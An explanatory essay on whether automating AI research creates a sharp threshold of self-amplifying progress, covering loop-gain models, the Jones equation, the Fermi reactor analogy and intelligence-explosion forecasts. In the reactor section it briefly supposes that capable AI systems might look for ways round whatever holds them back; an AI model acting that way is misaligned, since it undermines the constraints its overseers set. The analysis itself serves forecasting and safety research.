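# Is there a sharp threshold at which AI capability becomes self-amplifying?

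## What self-amplifying progress means, and three kinds of threshold

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI systems to help build the next ones. A better system can do more of that work, or do it faster, which helps produce an even better one. Some forecasters expect a point past which this process drives itself and progress becomes very fast. Others expect AI to speed up research by a bit more each year, with no such point.

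The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Economists and computer scientists have since modeled the idea mathematically, and in their models an explosion is one of several possible outcomes.

### How AI improves, and where AI does the work

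An AI model is a large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Given enough data, developers can get a better model by using more computing power for training or by finding better algorithms, meaning better model designs and training methods. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, based on the training computation needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text.

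Better algorithms come from researchers who think of changes and from experiments that test them. Experiments take a lot of computing power, because testing an idea usually means training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the other 90% for *experimental compute*, the computing power used to test ideas.

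AI enters this process mainly as labour, and using it this way is called *AI R&D automation*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the labour into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean). By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude could also run experiments towards a goal set by a person, repeatedly rewriting code, running it and timing it. People were still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that by September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development under human supervision, and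 that OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks.

### Feedback, and the trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

Automating AI R&D creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output becomes an input to its later output. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a policy paper, describes how better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think that most technologies arguably have feedback loops, and that AI has had them for a long time.

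People usually call the loop in AI "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, but they mean quite different things by it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the phrase even where humans still do almost all of the work, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it similarly broadly. By that definition, RSI began years ago, because programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, requires that a gain strengthen the capacity to make later gains, so repeatedly optimising a system does not qualify by itself. Other writers reserve the phrase for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that AI has not yet reached this point.

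Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has distinguished a "maximalist" form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies become more and more productive. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects both, along with about thirty other formulations going back to Good. The meaning of "self" is also unclear. An online post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes AI systems that do research and build other AIs from a single AI that rewrites its own design and keeps its memories and goals.

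So two people using different definitions can look at the same company and both be right when one says RSI began years ago and the other says it has not begun. Most of these definitions also leave open how strong the feedback is, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in thresholds. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down if good ideas ran out faster than its AI improved, while a laboratory full of people could be accelerating because of its AI. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain that they gave up RSI as a technical term to avoid this confusion, and ask how strong the feedback is instead.

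We can call that strength *loop gain*. It measures how much further improvement one unit of improvement brings about in the next round, after allowing for rising difficulty. Similarly, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, the sound dies away if it comes back weaker after each trip round the loop, and builds to a howl if it comes back stronger. The *critical point* is a gain of exactly one. Above it, progress is *self-amplifying*, meaning it speeds up even when people, chips and money stay fixed. In practice, none of the three has stayed fixed. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and growth like that can speed up progress without any help from AI.

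### The Jones equation

Many recent models of the loop build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to theories in which a larger research effort brings faster growth, because the history of industrialised countries did not fit them. In Jones's alternative, new ideas depend on researchers and on the ideas that already exist:

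dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which research increases it, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ, usually one or less, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their joint output by only about 41%.

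The last term, A^(1−β), is the effect of past progress on new progress, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, research would add to A in proportion to A's current size, so a constant number of researchers would make A grow by a constant percentage each year. If β is between zero and one, earlier discoveries still help, but less than proportionately. If β is above one, each discovery reduces even the absolute amount that the same research adds to A.

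Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates the range of β. The density of transistors on computer chips grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year for decades, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. This implies a β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, Jones puts β at about 3, taking λ as one.

The exponents in the equation are *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more new ideas, the elasticity of ideas with respect to researchers is 0.5.

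Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to add up feedback that travels by several routes. They multiply the elasticities along each route, then add the results. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that β is 0.6, so that the direct effect of existing efficiency on new progress has an elasticity of 0.4. Suppose also that 1% more efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capability yields 0.8% more new progress. The route through AI then contributes 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, and the total elasticity of new progress to existing progress is 0.8. If models became more useful in research and the elasticity of new progress to capability rose from 0.8 to 1.4, the total would rise to 1.1. If a shortage of experimental compute reduced that elasticity to zero, the AI route would contribute nothing, however capable the models were.

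Ord works through the case in which AI does all the research. Labour is then the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI runs on it, so if computing power is fixed, L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β. This exponent is greater than one when λ is greater than β, which means the extra AI labour adds more to research than the growing scarcity of ideas takes away. In this simple case, the loop gain is λ divided by β. It is a different number from the total elasticity, but both exceed one under the same condition.

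### Slowing down, holding steady, speeding up

One is the critical value because the growth rate of A is a ratio, dA/dt divided by A. If a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by less than 1%, the ratio falls, so growth slows in percentage terms. If it raises dA/dt by exactly 1%, the growth rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. If it raises dA/dt by more than 1%, the growth rate rises as A rises.

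A simplified equation, dA/dt = A^φ, shows how far apart these cases end up. Here φ is the total elasticity, A starts at 1, and one unit of time is how long A would take to double if dA/dt stayed at its initial value.

| φ | Growth rate when A has grown 100-fold, relative to the start | Time for A to grow 100-fold | Time for A to grow 10,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 18 | 198 |
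| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

In the bottom row, the second hundredfold gain takes a tenth as long as the first. The solution for that row is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which goes to infinity at t = 2.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. Proponents of such models usually think some limit will intervene first, but that the curve may still fit well over a large range of capability before then. One limit is the time it takes to design, train and test each new model. Ord shows that if this *cycle time* cannot shrink below some minimum, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity by any fixed date. The elasticities can also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building more than others, which could cause a spurt of self-amplifying progress that ends when the parts it helps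 less become the bottleneck.

### Three claims about a threshold

A person who says that AI progress has a threshold may be making any of these claims:

- Loop gain has a critical value.
- AI reaches that value at a particular level of capability.
- Passing it shows up as a *visible break*, a change in the measured pace of progress large enough to stand out from the earlier trend.

Good's sentence about the ultraintelligent machine combines the three kinds of threshold, but they are separate. Most of the disagreement is about where the critical point lies and whether anyone would notice AI passing it.

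The ratio argument above makes the existence of a critical value hard to dispute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) derives a similar condition from a much richer model, with several research sectors and an economy that pays for them. In that model, growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns. But whether progress is speeding up can depend on which reasonable scale is used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This is less of a problem for algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit, the amount of computation, than for general capability, which has no unit that everyone accepts.

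Tying the critical value to a level of capability requires a further argument. Eth and Davidson (2025), quoted by Cunningham, make this connection when they write that AI systems able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company "would represent a critical threshold". But loop gain also depends on how hard the remaining ideas are, how much compute is available for experiments and how long people take to check the results. The same model could therefore be part of a self-amplifying loop at one company and a fading one at another, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concludes that the crossing need not happen at any particular level of capability. The level of capability also doesn't show which side of the critical point AI is on now. That requires estimates of the elasticities, and a rough first attempt by Cunningham and colleagues puts the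 loop below the critical point but strengthening.

The simplified equation gives some reason to doubt that there would be a visible break. If φ is 0.95, just below the critical value, the growth rate falls to 0.79 of its starting level by the time A has grown 100-fold. If φ is 1.05, just above the critical value, it rises to 1.26 times its starting level. The first process is fading and the second is self-amplifying, but after a hundredfold improvement their growth rates still differ by less than a factor of 1.6. It would be hard to tell them apart with current measurements, since two estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, counting all stages of training, are 3.5-fold and 10-fold. A break would be much easier to see if loop gain jumped well past one in a short time.

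A visible break can also happen with loop gain below one. Suppose that φ is 0.5 and that a new AI tool doubles every researcher's output once. The growth rate immediately doubles. It then falls as further progress gets harder, and by the time A has quadrupled, it is back to where it was before the tool arrived.

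## The view that full automation of AI research is a sharp threshold

Some people think AI reaches the critical point when it can do all the work of AI research. Until then, people do part of the work, and better AI does not increase their number. Afterwards, the whole research workforce runs on chips, and each software improvement makes it bigger or better. They think progress could then speed up very quickly, possibly without any new chips.

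### Good's argument and its hidden premise

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. If it is also the best machine people can design, it can design a better one. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

This gives an endless series of improvements, but not necessarily an explosion, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine is 10 points better than its human designers on some scale of intelligence, the second is 5 points better than the first, the third is 2.5 points better than the second, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never get more than 20 points above the humans.

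So Good also needs the premise that the growing difficulty of the design problem does not cancel out the designer's extra ability. The philosopher David Chalmers called a version of this premise the proportionality thesis. In his formulation, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, increasing a system's intelligence by a given amount increases the intelligence of the systems it can design by the same amount, which is a loop gain of one.

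Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects an intelligence explosion, also describes how the premise could fail. If finding improvements means searching an exponentially large space, w units of work might yield a gain of only log(w). With a million units of work and logarithms to base 10, the gain is 6. Adding those 6 units to the next round's work raises the gain to only about 6.000003. He calls this an "intelligence fizzle" and thinks it unlikely, partly because of how far human ancestors surpassed chimpanzees.

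### The comparison with the first nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky's online post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) compares self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, and the 2013 paper develops the comparison. The physicist Enrico Fermi and colleagues built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which escape from the pile while others split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. Each added layer of bricks raises k slightly, because a neutron then has more chances to hit uranium before escaping.

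If k is below one, a single fission starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − k) fissions, counting the first. That is 10 fissions when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and about 1,700 when k is 0.9994. Once k reaches one, the average is infinite.

Fermi calculated that the pile would cross this line between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place, the team held the reaction down with rods that absorb neutrons, then pulled the last rod out a little at a time. After each pull, the radiation rose and levelled off. After the final pull, of twelve inches, k was 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising. It doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time it had risen about 16,000-fold.

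The team changed the pile gradually, adding bricks layer by layer and moving a rod by inches. A change in k of about a tenth of one percent, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, separates a pile whose reaction settles down from one whose reaction doesn't. This matters for the threshold view because it shows that a sharp change in behaviour doesn't require a sudden jump in the inputs.

The reaction's speed depends on how long each trip round the loop takes, as well as on the multiplication factor, k. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products, which slows the loop, and without them the pile's k would have been below one. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 without them, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast for the same k. AI improvement also has slow and fast routes. Building a chip factory takes years, while a company can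 put a software improvement to use almost immediately. Yudkowsky's explosion scenario needs a loop that sustains itself on the fast routes alone.

Yudkowsky does not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, and a footnote in the 2013 paper disclaims any argument by analogy. There are some important differences:

- A nuclear chain reaction repeats the same event, one fission after another, but a researcher can't make the same software improvement twice.
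- The bricks and rods fix k, and the neutrons don't change it however many there are. In AI research, each improvement changes the loop gain itself, by making AI a better researcher and by using up an easy idea. A loop that has passed the critical point could fall back below it.
- Fermi had a theory that gave k for each layer. Nobody can do that calculation for AI.

Another difference makes an explosion more likely. Companies, and perhaps capable AI systems, look for ways round whatever is holding them back, which uranium held in check by control rods can't do.

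### Eth and Davidson's argument

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) replace Good's ultraintelligent machine with a more specific concept, AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA). These systems could do every task in AI research and development well enough to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Eth and Davidson then ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the world's stock of chips stopped growing on the day ASARA arrived. They call this continued acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

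The argument starts with the size of the workforce. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. In 2025, Eth and Davidson put the number at hundreds of thousands and expected many millions within a few years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a day of research work takes an AI about 500,000 tokens. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be perhaps ten times higher or lower.

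This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need about as much computation to run as current ones. Eth and Davidson allow that the first ASARA might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

A one-time addition of even 20 million researchers would speed up research only temporarily. Eth and Davidson add that the workforce would keep growing. More efficient software doesn't produce more human researchers, but once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord uses this step to get from the Jones equation to the condition that λ must exceed β.

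Eth and Davidson illustrate the rest of the argument with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one "paper" a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same chips can run two researchers. Later doublings take more papers, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many more. The table adds a row to their two examples.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
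| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the fizzle, the number of papers needed for the next doubling triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes longer. In the explosion, the number of papers rises by only half each time, so in the model an infinite number of doublings happen within eight months. The dividing line is a doubling in the number of papers needed.

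Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use a quantity r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort on it doubles. It corresponds to loop gain and has a critical value of one. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings then take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if r is 0.7, and 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days if r is 3.

They think r could be above one because AI software seems to have improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Their best guess for r, with the number of chips fixed, is between about 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if people don't step in to prevent it.

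A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run, though Eth and Davidson think better-designed and smaller experiments could partly make up for this. Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. They suggest using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes 90% as long, any number fits into 20 months. Ord considers it very unlikely that the cycle time can keep shrinking towards zero, so progress probably can't follow the infinite curve in the toy model.

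### Why the last few percent of tasks matter so much

Full automation matters so much on this view, even though AI can already do a lot of the work, because the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation. The company has already run into this limit, as human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

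Suppose people keep 5% of research tasks and AI does the rest. Even if AI does its share instantly, research can go at most 20 times as fast as before. Eth and Davidson make the same point by noting that researchers who had spread their effort over all the tasks could put 20 times as much into the remaining 5%. That would be an enormous speed-up, but further improvements in AI can't raise the limit unless AI takes over more tasks.

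The next table shows how this affects loop gain, using invented numbers. The assumptions are that tasks follow one another in fixed proportions, that better software makes AI proportionally faster at its share of the tasks, and that loop gain would be 2 under full automation.

| Share of tasks AI does | Research speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast as people | Loop gain | Research speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast | Loop gain |
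| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 17 | 0.32 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 50 | 0.99 | 91 | 0.18 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1.82 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 |

When AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating 95% of the work speeds research up 17-fold, but the loop is still well below the critical point because making the AI even faster hardly helps. Loop gain passes one at just over 99% automation, so full automation isn't necessary for self-amplifying progress. But if the human share then stays fixed, the gain falls again as AI gets faster, which it doesn't do under full automation (the bottom row).

 

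The best reason for tying the threshold to full automation is that a lasting explosion needs the human share of the work to vanish, or at least to keep shrinking about as fast as AI speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which the human share only shrinks. In that model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can in principle produce explosive growth even though some tasks are not yet automated. The ceiling also depends on research needing its tasks in fixed proportions, so it would matter less if AI could find ways of doing research that skip the tasks only people can do.

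Yudkowsky would put the threshold lower still. His 2013 paper calls Good's ultraintelligent machine sufficient for an explosion but "far more than necessary". Natural selection can't write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human intelligence by trying vast numbers of variations. An AI that was worse at design than human computer scientists might therefore set off an explosion by testing many more designs than they can and using each improvement immediately. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know at what level of capability this would happen, and he gives any particular advance of this kind much less than a 50% chance of starting the explosion.

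### Who holds versions of the view in 2026

The policy paper by Chan and colleagues is probably the most prominent recent statement of this view. Its authors include Eth and Davidson, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, and they mainly analyze whether r would exceed one after full automation. They conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are likely approaching it, though they call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed.

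The Anthropic Institute, which published *When AI builds itself*, is more cautious about what would follow. It describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend in AI capabilities stalls. In the second, which the institute thinks is probably where current trends lead, AI does most of the development work while people still choose the directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly oversee and check the work. The pace of progress would then depend on computing power or on how fast AI finds more efficient algorithms. The institute considers this third future plausible but not inevitable. Its account makes full automation an important boundary, but the institute doesn't claim that loop gain would be above one beyond it.

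Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Clark, who heads the institute, sees a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Someone could accept that forecast and still expect any resulting acceleration in AI progress to die out.

### What follows from the argument, and what needs measuring

Under full automation, more efficient software supplies more researchers because the same hardware can run more copies. The effect of smarter software is less clear. Chan and colleagues assume that it increases the effective number of researchers in proportion, but admit that this is questionable. Their assumption could understate the effect, since no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one brilliant one.

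Whether the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder is an empirical question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". The relevant value of r is the one at the moment of full automation, with chips held fixed, and nobody has been able to observe it. Existing estimates come from years when people did the research and computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model includes economic feedback, and they list estimating the equivalent condition for it as future work.

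Eth and Davidson also accept that r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what any software can do on a given set of chips. They see no reason to think that limit lies just above the level of the first ASARA. By a rough estimate, a human brain does about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest AI training runs in 2025 used nearly 100 times as many, which suggests training could become much more efficient. They add that the earlier full automation comes, the less time r will have had to fall below one.

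Their argument supports a sharp threshold only in a limited sense. They stress that it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and they expect progress to speed up well before full automation. Even in their fizzle scenario, with r at 0.7, AI software improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the pace of AI progress in 2025, including that year's hardware growth.

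## The view that a critical point exists but is crossed without a visible break

Some researchers accept that loop gain has a critical value but doubt that anyone would notice AI passing it. Progress would look almost the same just before and just after the critical point, and any break in the trend would come later, if at all. Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences has developed this argument in the most detail. A separate result by the philosopher Toby Ord limits how explosive the growth could become afterwards.

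### Three quantities that set the loop gain

Burtsev models a whole research operation, including its people, chips and testing as well as its AI. Its capability, x, rises as it gets cheaper to complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps in x are equal percentage cuts in cost. Three quantities decide what a small improvement does to later progress:

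- The recursive gain, a, is how much a better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. If a is 3, raising x by 0.01 makes research about 3% more productive.
- The share of that gain that survives into the next system is χ (chi). AI-written code that fails its tests contributes nothing to the successor. χ can be high even with many people in the loop, if they check and merge the AI's work efficiently, and low in an automated laboratory whose results don't hold up.
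- The hardening of the research frontier, σ (sigma), is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If σ is 2, raising x by 0.01 makes research about 2% less productive.

If a is 3 and half of the gain survives (χ = 0.5), an improvement of 0.01 takes 2% and gives back 1.5%. Burtsev's version of loop gain, ℜ = χa/σ, is then 1.5/2 = 0.75. He calls it a reproduction number, like the number of people each case of a disease infects. Models of when human culture accumulates contain comparable ratios.

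The formula comes from following one piece of luck. Suppose a laboratory is progressing at speed v when it stumbles on an extra improvement, which puts its capability ahead of schedule by a small amount ξ. The laboratory has used up an idea, so its research immediately slows by vσξ. After a delay τ, which is the cycle time, the better AI is at work in the laboratory and speeds research up by vχa times the head start as it stood τ earlier. The head start therefore changes at the rate

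dξ/dt = −vσ·ξ(t) + vχa·ξ(t − τ)

To see whether it grows or shrinks, suppose that it changes at a constant percentage rate s, so that ξ is proportional to e^(st). Substituting this into the equation gives

s + vσ = vχa·e^(−sτ)

At the critical point the head start stays constant, so s is zero and the equation reduces to χa = σ, or ℜ = 1. The head start grows from cycle to cycle if χa is larger than σ and fades if it is smaller.

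The research speed, v, cancels out. A laboratory that doubles its speed by hiring people and buying chips gets the benefits of each improvement sooner, but it also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so ℜ does not change. The pace of progress therefore does not show whether a loop is self-amplifying. This holds only for the simplest version of the model. Burtsev notes that extra computing power could also shorten the cycle or help more AI-generated ideas survive into the next system, and the second would raise ℜ.

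The condition agrees with the earlier ones. If AI does all the research and the Jones equation holds, then χa equals λ and σ equals β, so ℜ equals λ/β. Burtsev also describes the condition as closely related to the elasticity condition of Cunningham and colleagues.

### Passing smoothly through zero

Close to the critical point, the growth rate of the head start is roughly

s ≈ vσ(ℜ − 1) / (1 + vσℜτ)

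The growth rate of a head start is proportional to ℜ − 1, so it passes smoothly through zero as ℜ passes one. Suppose the cycle time is half a year and vσ is 1 a year, which means that without any feedback research would lose 63% of its productivity each year. A head start would then shrink by about 3% a year at ℜ = 0.95 and grow by about 3% a year at ℜ = 1.05, where it would take 21 years to double.

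Faster research speeds up the amplification, but only up to a ceiling of ln ℜ/τ. An improvement can't help produce the next one until a full cycle has passed, so the head start is multiplied by at most ℜ per cycle. If ℜ is 1.5 and the cycle takes half a year, the head start can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of about 0.81. With vσ at 1, the actual rate is 0.29 a year. Making research ten times as fast raises it to 0.68, and a hundred times as fast raises it to 0.80.

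The ceiling matters to the dispute with people who expect a sharp threshold, because research might already be very fast by the time AI reaches the critical point. Even then, the crossing would be gradual. At ℜ = 1.05, making research a hundred times faster raises the growth rate of a head start only from about 3% to about 10% a year. A sudden change requires ℜ to jump well past one or the cycle to become very short.

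### A crossing that would be hard to see

In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, capability x is 0 today and 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm. The hardening is σ = β/(1 − x), where β is not the β in the Jones equation. Burtsev sets it to 2, so σ is 2 today and 4 halfway to the limit. The surviving share is χ = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). With k at 10, it rises from 0.5 today to 0.88 at x = 0.2 and 0.99 at x = 0.5.

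In the scenario with a = 3, ℜ starts at 0.75 and passes one near x = 0.11, as more of the AI's work carries over into the next system. It peaks at about 1.06 near x = 0.2, then falls below one again just past x = 0.3 because research keeps getting harder. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across tasks, at x = 0.5, so the self-amplifying period, when ℜ is above one, ends well before AGI.

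When the equation is solved with Burtsev's values, ℜ stays above one for nearly five years, and the speed at which x rises changes by less than 1% in that time. A chart of capability would be almost a straight line. Without the feedback, the pace would have fallen by half by the time x reached 0.3. The feedback prevents this expected slowdown, and the absence of a slowdown is much harder to notice than a speed-up.

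The table gives all the scenarios. ASI is artificial superintelligence, which Burtsev places at x = 0.8.

| Scenario | a | ℜ at the start | Highest ℜ | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above one | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
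| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, and the dates mean very little, because Burtsev chose the positions of AGI and ASI by hand and set the basic research speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with older surveys of experts. Nobody has estimated a, β or k from data.

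In the smooth-scaling scenario, feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years even though the loop never comes near the critical point, so feedback can matter even when the loop gain is below one. Feedback also builds up as capability rises, so scenarios with moderately different AGI dates differ enormously in the time from AGI to ASI.

ℜ is above one from the first day in the two fastest scenarios, so neither shows what a crossing looks like. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the real loop is below the critical point, so AI would have to cross that point to reach anything like those scenarios.

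The smooth crossing also depends on Burtsev's choice of a smooth curve for χ. Someone who expects a sharp threshold at full automation could accept all the equations and reject that curve. If a few tasks that only people can do hold up everything else, χ could stay low for years and then jump when AI takes over those tasks.

A scientific breakthrough could have a similar effect. In the a = 3 scenario, ℜ has fallen to 0.88 by x = 0.4. If a new kind of model then raised the paradigm's limit from 1 to 1.5, σ would drop from 3.3 to 1.8 and ℜ would jump to 1.6. Burtsev expects that progress could go through several such episodes, each ending as researchers use up the new ideas.

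Chips and electricity enter the model separately, as a limit on which capabilities a company can deploy. In Burtsev's illustration, ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. In the a = 3 scenario, hardware never holds progress back if eight times the computing power AGI needs is available when the software reaches AGI, but it delays ASI if only twice as much is available. ℜ at a given level of capability is the same in both cases.

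### Laboratories that are jointly above one

The AI industry as a whole can also pass the critical point without any single company passing it. Companies read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so an improvement at one raises research productivity at others.

Suppose there are two laboratories, and one unit of improvement at either leads to 0.8 units at the same laboratory in the next round and 0.3 units at the other (the numbers are invented). Each would be below the critical point if it worked alone, but together they have a loop gain of 1.1. If the first laboratory improves by one unit, the next round brings 0.8 units there and 0.3 at the other, a total of 1.1. The round after that brings 0.73 and 0.48, a total of 1.21.

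For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts the gains in a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the combined improvement eventually grows in each round. He compares three invented research worlds:

| Research world | Research effort | Cycle time (years) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed laboratories, the leader at exactly one | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
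| Open exchange, every laboratory below one | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs, each below one, jointly about 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The rival blocs put in the most effort and reach AGI first, but the open laboratories, which put in the least, get from AGI to ASI fastest because they share so much. A company could therefore correctly report that its own loop gain is below one while the industry's is above one.

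The result probably overstates what sharing can do. In Burtsev's equations, a laboratory's progress makes further research harder only for that laboratory. But companies working on the same kind of model draw on many of the same ideas, and once one of them publishes an improvement, the others can no longer discover it.

### How long acceleration stays hidden

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies the quality of AI software by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays the same when growth is steady but keeps shrinking when it accelerates. If accelerating growth has no delay in its feedback, quality reaches infinity after a finite time.

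Li and colleagues made the observer's task as easy as they could. The observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and how strong any acceleration would be. They calculated how many improvements the observer must see to keep the chance of error at 5% or less, whether or not progress is accelerating. In their example, loop gain is 1.39 and software initially doubles about every four and a half months.

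If each improvement is worth 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, and waiting for them takes about 6.6 months on average. By then improvements are arriving about two-thirds faster than at the start, and about 10 months remain before the model reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months. By then research is 11 times as fast as at the start, and less than two months remain.

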